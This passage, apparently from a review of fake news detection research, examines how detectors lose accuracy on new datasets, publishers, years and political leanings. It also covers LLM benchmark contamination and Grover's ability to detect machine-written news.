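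Mixed training produced much higher scores. With 200 labelled items from each dataset, 2,000 in all, DeBERTa came within two points of its average from full training on the same dataset. On Cidii it scored 0.94 instead of 0.44. An operator could label 200 items in a few days, so this seems practical. However, the test items had the same quirks as the training items, and 200 items may be enough for a detector to learn those quirks, as about 1% of ISOT was for Verma's simple classifier. A high score after a little local training shows that the detector has adapted to the dataset, but not necessarily that it has become better at recognising fake news.

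In a second version of this experiment, Dell'Oglio and colleagues trained on 40% of every dataset and tested on a pool containing 10% of each. DeBERTa scored 0.92 on the pool but averaged 0.81 across the ten separate test sets. About 62% of the pool came from ISOT, where DeBERTa scored 0.99, so its score of 0.59 on LIAR-PLUS had little effect on the pooled result. A single score for a "multi-domain" detector depends heavily on which dataset is the largest.

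Confidence scores are not much help in spotting these failures. Even in tests on its own dataset, DeBERTa classified a post about a new Covid-19 law project by the World Health Organization as fake with a probability of 0.999, and a remark that the Notre-Dame fire was horrible to watch as fake with a probability of 0.994. Dell'Oglio and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate types of error, so they can't be used to estimate how often confident mistakes occur. But an operator who acts only on confident flags will still act on some wrong ones.

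Small differences in these tables mean little. Horne's test set for the first design has 66 articles, so each is worth 1.5 points. DeBERTa scored 0.95 there in the main experiment but averaged 0.89 over five other runs with different random seeds. Drops of 40 or 50 points are far too large to come from this noise.

### Genre, topic and the meaning of the labels

To find the causes of the drop, Dell'Oglio and colleagues grouped the datasets by genre and by breadth of subject. By genre, six contain only articles and four contain posts, short claims or a mixture. By subject, six are broad and four are about a single subject or event. The researchers concluded that a change of genre is itself a substantial cause of failure, and that detectors trained on narrow datasets do badly on broad ones.

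The evidence that detectors do better on datasets similar in genre or topic to their training data is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. Some of the discussion treats the training dataset as the test dataset. Going by the table's description, DeBERTa averaged 0.57 on article datasets and 0.53 on the others when trained on an article dataset. When trained on a dataset of posts or short claims, it averaged 0.55 on articles and 0.52 on posts and short claims, so matching the genre did not help in that case. Sorting by topic gives similar results. Detectors trained on broad datasets scored 0.58 on broad datasets and 0.51 on narrow ones, while those trained on narrow datasets scored 0.53 on broad ones and 0.52 on narrow ones.

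These gaps of up to seven points are small compared with the drop of about 30 points that follows any change of dataset. Most of the loss must come from something more specific than broad genre or topic, such as each dataset's publishers, years and labelling rules.

Label definitions affect some of the scores. FakeVsSatire and Horne label satire as real. Qwen3 classified 99% of the satirical articles in FakeVsSatire as fake, which counted as errors, although many readers would agree that a satirical story is not true. But in the leave-one-out tests, removing both datasets from training hardly changed DeBERTa's average over the other eight.

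DeBERTa's individual scores moved much more. They rose from 0.44 to 0.57 on Cidii and fell from 0.65 to 0.56 on Celebrity, although the two removed datasets make up only about 1% of the training items. The score on a left-out dataset can evidently depend on small changes in the training mix, so the average over ten is more reliable than any single score.

The design cannot separate the possible causes of a detector's failure, as Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge. If a detector trained on ISOT fails on NDF, several differences between the datasets could explain it. NDF covers different subjects, years and sources, it includes social media posts, and people judged each of its items individually. To measure the effect of one difference, a researcher has to hold the others constant, for example by testing on the same publishers a year later. The misinfo-general benchmark, described in the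 next section, does this.

### MERMAID: sending each text to a specialist

Several research groups have built detectors for domains that are absent from the training data. Liguori, Pisani and colleagues (2025) introduced one, called MERMAID, in *Breaking domain barriers*. It is a mixture of experts, which combines the verdicts of several specialised models. A small network called the gate sets how much weight each verdict gets for a particular text.

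For an article about a new epidemic, the gate might give a weight of 0.7 to an expert on Covid-19 and 0.3 to an expert on politics. If the first expert's estimated probability that the article is false is 0.9 and the second's is 0.4, the weighted average is 0.75. The gate bases these weights on the text because nobody can supply the right domain label for a new subject.

Liguori and colleagues train each expert on one known domain, then fine-tune it on data from the others. They then merge related experts so that fewer models have to run. In their own experiments on five datasets, the method worked with either no examples or a few examples from the new domain.

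In the mixed-training design of Dell'Oglio and colleagues, MERMAID averaged 0.66, compared with 0.81 for DeBERTa, and scored 0.25 on Cidii, far worse than guessing. The researchers suspected that the gate was sending nearly everything to the same expert, which they call routing collapse, and used two measures to check.

- **Gate entropy** measures how widely the gate spreads its weight for a text. It is 0 if one expert gets everything.
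- **The coefficient of variation** measures how unevenly the total weight falls on the experts. It is 0 if all get the same share, and with ten experts it can reach 3, when a single expert gets everything.

The entropy on FakeVsSatire was 0.002 and the coefficient was 2.998. These values alone don't prove a collapse, because a perfect gate would also send every article from that dataset to the same specialist. The mixed test set, with 40 items from each dataset, is better evidence. A gate that separated the ten domains would spread this set evenly over ten experts, and the coefficient would be close to 0. It was 2.42, about what it would be if one expert received four-fifths of the texts.

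The cause seems to be that MERMAID has to use the same few examples to learn both how to tell false from true in each domain and which expert suits which text. Dell'Oglio and colleagues raised the training sample from 200 to 400 items per dataset on six datasets that were large enough. MERMAID's score rose from 0.47 to 0.68 on Celebrity and from 0.52 to 0.82 on Cidii. But it fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on ISOT and from 0.64 to 0.54 on the mixed test, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Dell'Oglio and colleagues also kept the settings from MERMAID's original paper but tuned most of the other trained detectors for each dataset.

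MERMAID did better in the leave-one-out design, where it had tens of thousands of training items. It averaged 0.63 against DeBERTa's 0.60 and was the best trained detector on six of the ten datasets. Its largest gains over DeBERTa were on NDF (0.66 against 0.47) and PolitiFact (0.81 against 0.67), but on Infodemic it flagged almost every post as false. Routing helps a little when there is plenty of varied training data, but an operator facing a new subject with few labels would be better off with DeBERTa.

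### Rougher labels, or different features

Another approach is to train on many more publishers and accept less accurate labels. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, tested this with NELA-GT-2019, a collection of over a million articles with publisher-level labels. They trained on about 408,000 of the articles and tested on ISOT, FakeNewsNet and a dataset from a Kaggle data science competition.

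BERT trained on ISOT alone had a macro F1 of 0.999 on ISOT, 0.354 on the Kaggle set and 0.224 on FakeNewsNet. The last score is about what BERT would get by labelling nearly all of the FakeNewsNet articles fake, a tendency DeBERTa also showed in the leave-one-out tests. When Kishi and colleagues added the NELA articles to the training data, F1 rose by an average of 27 points on unfamiliar datasets and fell by only 0.7 points on familiar ones.

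Nearly all of the gain came from NELA. BERT trained on NELA alone scored 0.671 on Kaggle, 0.600 on FakeNewsNet and 0.961 on ISOT. Adding one of these smaller datasets to the training data usually lowered its scores slightly on the other two. A wide range of publishers therefore helped BERT transfer to new datasets more than carefully chosen articles did.

Kishi and colleagues also tried using the NELA articles without their labels, through a method called virtual adversarial training. The method finds the small change to an article's numerical representation that would alter the detector's verdict most, then trains the detector to give the same verdict despite that change. It raised F1 on familiar datasets by 0.7 points but helped much less on unfamiliar ones. For BERT trained on Kaggle and tested on ISOT, the method lowered the score from 0.816 to 0.616, probably because it made the detector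 apply the wrong rule more consistently.

Hoy and Koulouri (2025), in *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models*, took a less favourable view of publisher-level labels. In a 2022 study, they had trained detectors on one political news dataset and tested them on others, and accuracy fell by about 30%. Since all four datasets in that study were about politics, a change of broad subject could not explain the fall. Features based on particular words reflected the topics of the training data. Measures of style were less tied to topic but also transferred poorly.

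In their 2025 study, Hoy and Koulouri trained detectors on NELA articles from 2020 and 2021 and tested them on a private collection of web addresses shared on Facebook, which an outside fact-checking organisation had labelled by hand. Detectors that used style, such as word length, sentence complexity and emotional tone, were more reliable on the Facebook articles than those based on word counts, BERT or the language model LLaMA. Accuracy improved further when they added what they call social-monetisation features: the number of advertisements on the page, links to other sites, and buttons for sharing on Facebook and X.

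Hoy and Koulouri's choice of test set could explain why they disagree with Kishi and colleagues about BERT. All of ISOT's labels and many of FakeNewsNet's depend on the publisher, so a detector that has learned to recognise types of publisher will do well on them. Kishi and colleagues also don't report removing outlets that appear in both NELA and the test sets. The Facebook labels come from checks of individual items, which is closer to a veracity detector's purpose, so BERT's poor results in Hoy and Koulouri's tests are probably a better guide to how it would perform in practice.

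Among the monetisation features, the number of advertisements helps to identify websites that publish falsehoods for money, but it describes the website rather than the article. A detector relying on it would flag an accurate report on a local paper's page full of advertisements and miss a false story on a government-funded site without any. Publishers can also remove share buttons much more easily than they can change how they write.

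### Did the prompted models already know the answers?

Zero-shot Qwen3 averaged 0.73 in the leave-one-out design of Dell'Oglio and colleagues, 13 points above DeBERTa. Its scores differed significantly from those of only a few other methods, because there were just ten datasets. It also made different mistakes. On ISOT it flagged almost none of the Reuters articles but missed 48% of the fake articles, and on the Syrian war dataset it missed 91% of the false reports. It takes about 1.5 seconds per text, several hundred times as long as DeBERTa.

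The main objection to this result is that the test sets are old and public. Training data drawn from a large part of the web may include the datasets themselves, with their labels, or the fact-checks behind them, a problem called benchmark contamination. Even if it includes neither, the training data of a 2025 model contains a lot of information about the Notre-Dame fire and Covid-19 that nobody had when the rumours were new. Such information isn't available for breaking news.

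Almost four-fifths of Qwen3's lead over DeBERTa comes from Cidii, NDF and Infodemic. The objection is strongest for the last two, because they cover heavily reported events that were years old when Qwen3 was trained. Qwen3 did worse than DeBERTa on ISOT and the two datasets with satire.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues think that contamination had a limited effect, because the prompted models often did worse when their prompts contained examples from another dataset. Llama 3, for instance, scored 0.74 on ISOT with no examples and 0.63 with examples from the other nine datasets. But misleading examples could also confuse a model that had seen the answers, so the drop is weak evidence of what it remembers. Qwen3's scores of only 0.75 on ISOT and 0.58 on LIAR-PLUS are stronger evidence, because both would have been much higher if it had memorised the labels. It could still have read about many of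 the individual stories.

Xu and Yan (2025), in *TripleFact*, tried to measure the problem directly. Their framework has three parts:

1. They wrote 100 true and 100 false news statements, with the false ones meant to fool language models. One described a treaty in which Ukraine gave up Crimea in 2024. The model has to judge each statement from what it already knows.
2. Every six hours for a week, their software collected current topics from X, turned posts into claims and searched Google for relevant pages. The model judged 157 such claims with the help of these pages. The correct answers came from fact-checkers several days later, so they could not have been in anyone's training data.
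3. They replaced the names in LIAR2, an enlarged version of LIAR, with invented ones. "Pfizer" became "VaxGen", for example, with a short note that VaxGen is a pharmaceutical company. A model that had been relying on remembered names should do worse on the new version.

The combined score is

score = (1 + b) × (h + w) / 2

where h is the F1 on the new statements and w is the accuracy on the live claims, multiplied by the share of answers that cite at least three of the retrieved pages. The correction b is the accuracy on LIAR2 with invented names minus the accuracy with the real ones. It is negative if the model does worse without the real names, and this lowers the score.

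Xu and Yan deliberately contaminated OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to see what effect this had, fine-tuning it on increasing amounts of four kinds of material. The table gives the results for the largest amount.

| Added material | New statements (h) | Live claims (w) | Effect of invented names (b) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.62 | +0.03 | 0.53 |
| General material on similar subjects | 0.42 | 0.57 | +0.02 | 0.51 |
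| Material about the test items | 0.47 | 0.56 | −0.05 | 0.49 |
| Test items without labels* | 0.47 | 0.68 | −0.08 | 0.53 |
| Test items with labels | 0.52 | 0.85 | −0.18 | 0.56 |

*For LIAR2, this row used the labelled training items instead.

Training the model on the answers to the live test raised its score on those claims by 23 points. Xu and Yan describe this as the amount by which contamination inflates conventional evaluations, but they measured it on their own live test. The effect can be that large, but a model that came across LIAR once among trillions of words would probably remember much less than one that went through the test items three times in dedicated training.

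The combined score stayed between 0.49 and 0.57 throughout because the penalty for relying on names happened to cancel most of the gains. Xu and Yan take this stability as evidence that their framework resists contamination, but the penalty might not offset the gains as closely with another model or another kind of contamination.

The results for models without added contamination are more useful for judging Qwen3's lead. Xu and Yan tested 17 models from 2025 or earlier. When names in the LIAR2 statements were replaced with invented ones, ten models did worse, most by less than five points and the worst by ten, while seven did slightly better. This gives little sign that the models had memorised the verdicts, but the test is indirect. Accuracy was only around 0.3 with the original names, and a model that remembered a sentence might recognise it even with a different name. GPT-4o mini replaced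 the names, and about 15% of its new versions needed correction.

The new statements were much harder for the models than the old benchmarks. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, one of the models that Dell'Oglio and colleagues used, averaged 0.71 on their ten datasets but only 0.33 on Xu and Yan's statements. The false statements were unusually deceptive, so the gap exaggerates the effect of their recency. Still, the model's training data ended in March 2023, so it could not have covered treaties signed in 2024.

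The models did much better when given search results. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.88 on the live claims, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.80. Memory of old benchmarks can't explain o1-preview's score, so the ability to compare a claim with evidence seems to carry over to new events.

Kishi and colleagues' experiment is another reason not to treat zero-shot prompting as a general solution. Their prompted LLaMA 3.1 scored 0.667 on Kaggle, 0.604 on FakeNewsNet and 0.851 on ISOT. BERT trained on NELA scored about the same on the first two and 11 points higher on the third. Another prompted model, GPT-OSS-20B, labelled far too many articles fake and did worse than both on all three datasets. Larger models would probably score higher, but they are also more likely to have learned the answers in training. A fair test of any of these models requires articles newer than its training data.

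## Unseen publishers, politics and years: the misinfo-general benchmark

When a detector moves from one dataset to another, several things usually change at once. Verhoeven and colleagues built the misinfo-general benchmark to measure these changes separately. It contains 4.2 million articles, more than ninety times as many as ISOT, from 488 publishers between 2017 and 2022.

The design relies on a distinction between two kinds of distribution shift. If x is a text and y is its label, the data that a detector meets follow the joint distribution

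p(x, y) = p(y | x) × p(x)

In a covariate shift, the distribution of texts, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label for a given text, p(y | x), stays the same. Moving from ISOT to a dataset that counts satire as real changes p(y | x) too, and better analysis of the text can't help a detector anticipate that change. Verhoeven and colleagues wanted to simulate covariate shifts, so they needed one labelling rule for the whole collection.

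### Closing off the shortcuts

Each article takes its label from its outlet's rating on Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website that rates news outlets for factual reliability and political leaning. Using a single rater avoids the mismatched definitions that complicate comparisons between older datasets. The website also sorts unreliable outlets by type, so researchers can leave out outlets of one political leaning or one type at a time.

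Verhoeven and colleagues removed duplicate articles, which cause two problems. If one copy is in the training data and another in the test data, a detector can use the label it memorised in training, as it could for 19% of the test articles in ISOT. Outlets of all kinds also reprint agency reports, so the same text can be labelled "reliable" in one place and "unreliable" in another, and no detector could get both right.

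They also masked self-references, where an outlet names itself. Otherwise, a detector could recognise an unreliable site by its name in a signature or newsletter advert, as easily as it could recognise real news in ISOT by the "(Reuters)" tag.

With hundreds of publishers, a detector can't rely on another shortcut, the house style of a single news agency. It has to find features that many reliable outlets share or learn each outlet's habits separately. Masking outlets' names doesn't prevent the second. Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, deleted 4,100 words and phrases that name news sites before training a set of older detectors. One of these, based on word frequencies, still had an AUC of 0.97 on outlets it had seen in training, but only 0.72 on outlets it had not. (The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability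 that a randomly chosen fake article gets a higher score than a randomly chosen credible one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Bozarth and Budak suspected that the cause was small customs such as the *New York Times*'s habit of calling the president "Mr."

Dates can also reveal the label. In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (2021), a classifier that used only the first three digits of each tweet's ID number matched the best published results on Twitter16, a common rumour dataset. Those digits depend on when the tweet was posted, which evidently differed between the classes. A dataset that covers reliable and unreliable outlets over the same years is less prone to this problem.

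### Six kinds of change

For each kind of change, Verhoeven and colleagues left some articles out of training and tested the detector twice. The in-distribution test uses new articles of the kind it trained on, and the out-of-distribution test uses the kind they left out. The table gives the MCC of their baseline detector. The uniform split, which divides the articles at random, serves as a reference.

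| What is new in the second test | What stays broadly the same | In distribution | Out of distribution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uniform split) | Everything | 0.46 | | |
| Time: other years | Publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Event: Covid-19 | Publishers | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| Topic | Publishers | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Publisher | Years, range of politics | 0.48 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
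| Political bias: left-leaning outlets | Years | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Political bias: right-leaning outlets | Years | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| Type of misinformation: "questionable" sources | Years | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |

Media Bias/Fact Check labels outlets "questionable" for extreme bias, propaganda, poor sourcing or fabricated stories, and puts conspiracy and pseudoscience sites in a separate category. A detector trained without any "questionable" sources has to recognise them from what it learned about other kinds of unreliable outlet. The loss of 0.20 indicates that "questionable" outlets share only some features with those other kinds.

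If both classes are equally common and the detector is equally accurate on each, accuracy is (1 + MCC) / 2. An MCC of 0.46 then corresponds to 73% accuracy and 0.19 to about 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Even 73% is too low for unsupervised use. If 1% of the articles on a platform came from unreliable outlets, and the detector was right 73% of the time on each class, about 37 of every 38 articles it flagged would come from reliable outlets.

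The six changes partly overlap. A new year brings new events and topics, and leaving out a political side also leaves out all of its publishers. In the publisher split, where the unfamiliar outlets have mixed politics, the score falls by 0.11. It falls by 0.19 for unfamiliar left-leaning outlets and 0.37 for right-leaning ones, so politics seems to add considerably to the loss. The comparison is rough because each split leaves a different set of articles to train on, and even the in-distribution scores vary from 0.43 to 0.56.

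### Why a new event did no harm

The detector did slightly better on articles about the pandemic than on the rest, even though the pandemic brought a new disease, new public figures and new vocabulary. The usual worry is that veracity detectors will do badly on breaking news, because they can't learn about an event before it happens.

The likely reason is that it had been trained on articles from the same publishers. An outlet that wrote about migration in loaded language and with few named sources probably wrote about vaccines in the same way. Since each article takes its outlet's label, recognising the outlet's style is enough to classify the article correctly, whatever its subject. The gain of 0.03 is too small to read much into.

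Bozarth and Budak had found something similar in coverage of the 2016 American election. They trained each detector on articles from before a given date and tested it on those from the next three to seven days. They compared ten random dates with the dates of party conventions, debates and scandals, such as the release of the Hollywood tape of Donald Trump and the FBI's announcements about Hillary Clinton's emails. The text-based detectors made about as many errors after the big events as after the random dates. The one exception among the five detectors was HOAX, which uses only data on who shared an article. Its false-positive rate was 10 percentage points higher after scandals, perhaps because people briefly changed what they shared.

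An article's subject did matter in that study. All the text-based detectors wrongly flagged credible outlets' articles about scandals more often than their articles about policy or the election itself. A respectable paper's scandal story uses much of the same vocabulary as a fake one. In misinfo-general, unfamiliar topics also lowered the detector's performance (by 0.08), though less than unfamiliar publishers did.

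The Covid-19 result does not show that a detector can check claims about a new disease, because the benchmark counted a flag as correct even when an unreliable site had accurately reported the day's infection figures. In the ten-dataset comparison, DeBERTa flagged most of the true Covid-19 posts as false when it had not been trained on that collection.

### Why a new political side did

The detector's performance fell almost twice as much when the unfamiliar outlets leaned right as when they leaned left. A plausible explanation is that more of the unreliable outlets lean right. Bozarth and Budak, who also took their labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, had far fewer left-leaning fake news sites than right-leaning ones. If misinfo-general has a similar imbalance, leaving right-leaning outlets out of training removes most of the examples from which a detector could learn what unreliable news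 looks like. The detector still separated the remaining outlets better than in any other split, with an MCC of 0.56, but the features it relied on were of little use for right-leaning outlets.

If most unreliable articles in the training data come from the right, the detector learns to treat words common on the right as evidence of unreliability. It will then tend to flag a careful conservative newspaper along with the hoax sites.

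Bozarth and Budak looked for this error. They reviewed 23 published detectors and asked for the code of 17, but could obtain and use only five. They trained these five on election articles from 90% of the news sites in their collection, tested them on articles from the other 10%, and repeated this with ten random selections of sites. All five had a higher false-positive rate for credible right-leaning outlets than for credible left-leaning ones, although for one detector the difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests.

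The size of the gap depended on the detector's design. HOAX had the best F1 of the five, 0.42, but its false-positive rate was 40 percentage points higher for credible outlets on the right than for those on the left. Its miss rate was also 57 points higher for fake articles from the left than for those from the right. NELA, which measures style, emotion and complexity instead of counting particular words, had an F1 of 0.39. Its false-positive gap was 10 points, and it missed fake articles from both sides equally often. Switching from HOAX to NELA could therefore remove most of the political bias while lowering F1 by 0.03.

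Another possible explanation, which Bozarth and Budak take from a 2018 book by Benkler and colleagues, is that some established right-leaning outlets repeated false claims that had started on fake news sites. If so, some of the apparent false positives were correctly flagged, and their "credible" label was wrong. Testing this would require checking a sample of the flagged articles, because publisher-level labels don't show whether an individual article is accurate.

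Four of the five detectors also flagged credible sites with little traffic more often than popular ones, and two flagged credible sites no more than three years old more often than older ones. These small and new outlets are the least able to absorb the damage from false flags, which a later section describes.

An overall score can hide such failures. Suppose one-eighth of the credible articles on a platform come from right-leaning outlets, and a detector wrongly flags 45% of them but only 5% of the other credible articles. Its overall false-positive rate is 10%, which looks tolerable. When Verhoeven and colleagues used the articles' metadata to examine their results, they found failures that the usual classification scores did not make obvious.

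### How quickly detectors age

The loss of 0.13 across years appears to show that detectors go out of date, but earlier work suggests that this happens slowly. *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack* (Horne, Nørregaard and Adali, 2019) followed 48 sources of American political news for forty weeks in 2018, split equally among mainstream, unreliable and strongly biased sources. Its detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and was trained on only the first two weeks of articles. It used nearly 200 measures of each article, from punctuation and sentence length to emotional tone.

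Over the next 38 weeks, its AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.87 for telling unreliable articles from mainstream ones, and from 0.87 to 0.83 for telling strongly biased articles from mainstream ones. Horne and colleagues described this decline as slower than they had expected, though later papers cite the study as evidence of a significant decline. Combining features helped, since with writing style alone the AUC for unreliable articles fell by 20 points.

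The two studies are hard to compare directly, since one reports AUC over months and the other MCC over years, but in both, the detector's performance fell about as much on new publishers as it did over time. When Horne and colleagues left ten random sources out of training, the AUC for unreliable news averaged 0.86, compared with 0.94 for familiar sources. Across the selections, it ranged from about 0.40, which is worse than guessing, to 1.0. Some of this spread comes from selections with few articles or with nearly all their sources in one class, but a newsroom checking a handful of new sites would face the same unpredictability.

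Regular retraining nearly eliminated the effect of time. When Horne and colleagues retrained the detector every week, its AUC at the end of the period was up to 0.08 higher than without retraining. Eight weeks of recent articles worked almost as well as the whole archive. Retraining this often is only practical with publisher-level labels, because a new article from a rated outlet is labelled as soon as it appears, while a fact-check can take days.

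Retraining helps less with new publishers, since a site that started last week has no rating. New sites keep appearing while old ones close. Bozarth and Budak note that over 30% of the fake news sites active in 2016 had since shut down, and Xiao and Mayer cite a 2021 survey that found a median lifespan of four years among 283 misinformation sites. The publisher split may therefore be a better guide than the time split for a detector in long-term use.

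Publishers may also change on purpose. Horne and colleagues simulated several ways for unreliable sites to confuse a detector:

- **Copying.** The sites mixed sentences from mainstream reports into their own articles. In practice they could hide these from readers by giving the text the same colour as the background. A detector without retraining got steadily worse as the amount of copying grew. One that retrained weekly lost accuracy at first and recovered within weeks, because the unreliable sentences were still there to learn from.
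- **Good behaviour.** The sites published ordinary news for up to eight weeks, so that the detector would learn the wrong lesson and start to flag mainstream outlets. It mostly let the sites' own articles through instead, and it recovered almost immediately when they returned to their usual material.
- **Blocking.** The sites stopped the detector's operator from downloading their articles, although readers could still see and share them. Nothing happened for eight weeks. Then the last old examples dropped out of the training data and performance collapsed. A single site could cause a large drop if it was the most prolific one.

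Horne and colleagues suggest that a detector should monitor its supply of articles, and stop retraining or go back to older examples when that supply runs out.

### An outlet's reputation and an article's truth

The main objection to misinfo-general is that it doesn't measure veracity detection at all, because its labels rate the outlet and not the article.

Publisher-level labels could give even a perfect veracity detector a low score. Suppose a test set has 500 articles from reliable outlets, all true, and 500 from unreliable outlets, of which 30% are false. A perfect detector would flag only the 150 false articles. Scored against publisher-level labels, it would have 150 true positives, 350 false negatives and no false positives, for an MCC of 0.42. That is lower than the baseline detector's 0.46 in the uniform split. The 30% is invented, but at any plausible rate a perfect detector would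 lose marks for not flagging true articles from unreliable outlets.

The result for Llama 3 8B, a general language model, is ambiguous in the same way. Its MCC was only 0.25, which may mean that it judged the articles badly, or that it passed many articles from unreliable outlets because there was nothing wrong with them.

Verhoeven and colleagues answer that misinformation changes much faster than moderators can label it. Nobody could check 4.2 million articles by hand, and a collection small enough to check would have too few publishers, years and topics to vary one while holding the others fixed. Horne and colleagues similarly defend such labels because they cost much less than fact-checking single articles, and detectors trained on them can still recognise articles from extremely unreliable or extremely biased outlets.

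This reply is more convincing for the differences between scores than for the scores themselves. If label noise lowers the in-distribution and out-of-distribution results by about the same amount, the gap between them still measures the effect of the change. *Higher Ground?* (Bozarth, Saraf and Budak, 2020) gives some support for this. It compared several lists of fake news sites on coverage of the 2016 election and found that the measured amount of fake news varied greatly from list to list, but its changes over time were moderately consistent.

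The noise is not always equal, however. Xiao and Mayer cite research in which labels for whole outlets were poor proxies for single articles and concealed differences in quality between subjects. For example, an outlet may report sport accurately but invent stories about vaccines. Bozarth and Budak found that four of their five detectors missed fake outlets' articles about the election more often than those about scandals or policy. They admit that many of the election articles may have been accurate. In misinfo-general, part of the loss on a new topic or a new political side could have the same cause, but it is harder to explain the whole of a drop from 0.56 to 0.19 this way.

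The reply also fails if someone wants to use the detector on individual articles. Xiao and Mayer tested a published neural network trained on ISOT and reproduced its accuracy of over 99% on that dataset. They then ran it on 100 articles from Reuters and 100 from the *New York Times*, all collected in May 2023. It classified 73% of the Reuters articles and 67% of the *Times* articles as true. When they made half the articles in each set false by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics, while keeping the style, accuracy on both sets was about 50%, the same as guessing.

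Horne and colleagues acknowledge that their methods "cannot distinguish between a well-written lie and truth." They think such detectors could be useful against sites that publish large amounts of sensational material, where style is part of the strategy. Publisher-level labels may be adequate for a system that ranks unfamiliar outlets for a human reviewer, but not for one that tags individual articles as "false".

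### How rarely researchers run these tests

Few studies test detectors on new publishers or later dates, though such tests take little work compared with building a detector. Xiao and Mayer found that fewer than 10% of the methods in their review were tested on data from the time of the study, and fewer than 5% were tested in real time. Among the papers on whole articles, 60% compared their method with others but did not try it on a new dataset, and 42% trained and tested on the same news story or topic, such as the 2016 election. Meanwhile, about 70% of the papers that gave performance figures reported accuracy above 80% on at least one task.

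The random 80/20 split remains the standard, but Bozarth and Budak's results show how it can mislead someone choosing between detectors. On their election data, the style-based NELA detector had an AUC of 0.80 in a random split, 0.82 on later articles and 0.73 on new outlets, so it lost little. The word-frequency detector that scored 0.97 on the other collection would have looked far better than NELA in a random split, but no better on unfamiliar sites. Bozarth and Budak dropped another detector, which relied on the HTML code of web pages, after a similar check in which its AUC was 0.92 on the sites it had trained on and 0.69 on others. Methods that count advertisements and share buttons may have the same weakness, because they also depend on how a site's pages are built.

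Detectors performed much worse in the few real-time tests in Xiao and Mayer's review. One detector classified websites by their hosting, domain registration and security certificates. Every reliable site in its training data was still online, but only 34% of the misinformation sites were, so it may have learned to recognise abandoned websites. In real time it also had to handle sites from across the web, most of which carry no news.

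## Grover and its successors: recognising text from an unfamiliar language model

Veracity detectors lose accuracy on articles from unfamiliar publishers, and authorship detectors can similarly lose accuracy on text from an unfamiliar generator. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with Grover, a model that could both write news articles and recognise machine-written ones. They wanted to find out what propagandists could do with such a model before any of them used one on a large scale.

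### How Grover wrote news and recognised it

Grover treats an article as five fields: the website's domain, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can write an article from a headline but can't easily write a headline for an existing article. Zellers and colleagues marked where each field begins and ends, randomly split the fields of each training article into two groups, and trained the model to predict one group from the other. A user can then supply a domain, a date and a headline, such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", and Grover writes the body word by word until it produces the body's end marker. It can then generate an author's name and a better headline.

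Grover was trained on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters and cost about $25,000 to train. Paid raters gave propaganda rewritten by Grover an average trustworthiness score of 2.42 out of 3, compared with 2.19 for the human originals.

To make a detector, Zellers and colleagues took a copy of Grover from an earlier stage of training and fine-tuned it on 5,000 human-written articles and 5,000 generated ones. They trained three other detectors in the same way: BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and FastText, a simple classifier that uses short word sequences. The table shows the share of new articles that each detector classified correctly, at the sampling settings where it was least accurate. Guessing would give 50%.

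| Detector | Detector's parameters | Grover generator, 124 million | Grover generator, 355 million | Grover generator, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 99.8% | 98.7% | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355 million | 98.7% | 91.0% | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 88.0% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340 million | 93.7% | 78.9% | 68.0% |
| Grover | 124 million | 90.0% | 79.4% | 71.3% |
| FastText | 11 million | 70.0% | 65.4% | 63.8% |

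Zellers and colleagues concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself, so developers should release their generators. But more than half of Grover's lead over GPT-2 as a detector came from its size. On text from the largest generator, the biggest Grover detector beat the GPT-2 detector by 21 points, while a Grover detector the same size as GPT-2 beat it by only 9. Grover had also been trained entirely on news, unlike GPT-2.

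Each detector in the table was trained on thousands of articles from the generator it was tested on. In a harder test, only 16 to 256 of the machine-written training articles came from the largest Grover, and the rest came from a smaller Grover. Accuracy on the largest Grover's articles was around 78%, compared with about 50% without the smaller Grover's articles. A detector trained only on Grover's articles also recognised news by the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy, but this is an easy test of transfer because GPT-2 has the same architecture as Grover.

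Unlike Grover, later models don't seem to be especially good at recognising their own writing, at least when simply prompted to classify a text. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) compared models' accuracy on their own texts with their accuracy on texts by 14 other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, Mixtral 8x22B and GLM-4-32B showed no significant difference, and DeepSeek-V3 was 3.6 points less accurate on its own texts.

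### The traces a detector learns, and what changes them

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one, and the way it picks leaves a trace. Grover used nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable words that together make up a share p of the probability, such as 96%, and never picks any of the others. A human writer uses one of those improbable words every so often. If each word that a person writes has an independent chance p of being in the permitted set, the chance that a whole article of n words stays inside it is

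pⁿ

With p at 0.96, the chance that human-written text contains no improbable word is about 2% for 100 words and one in 700 million for 500 words. A long article without a single improbable word therefore almost certainly came from the model.

Text generated without the restriction is detectable for a different reason. Grover had learned only from human text, so an odd word picked at random could lead it into a passage unlike anything in its training data. Its writing then drifted further from human writing as the article went on. Detection was hardest between these extremes, when p was about 0.94 to 0.98.

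Detecting the missing words requires information about which words the generator gave a low probability. Zellers and colleagues suggest that this is why Grover detected Grover-written articles better than BERT did. It also explains generator shift, the distribution shift that follows a change of generator or of the way someone uses it. A new model ranks words differently, so the gap the old detector relies on may no longer be there.

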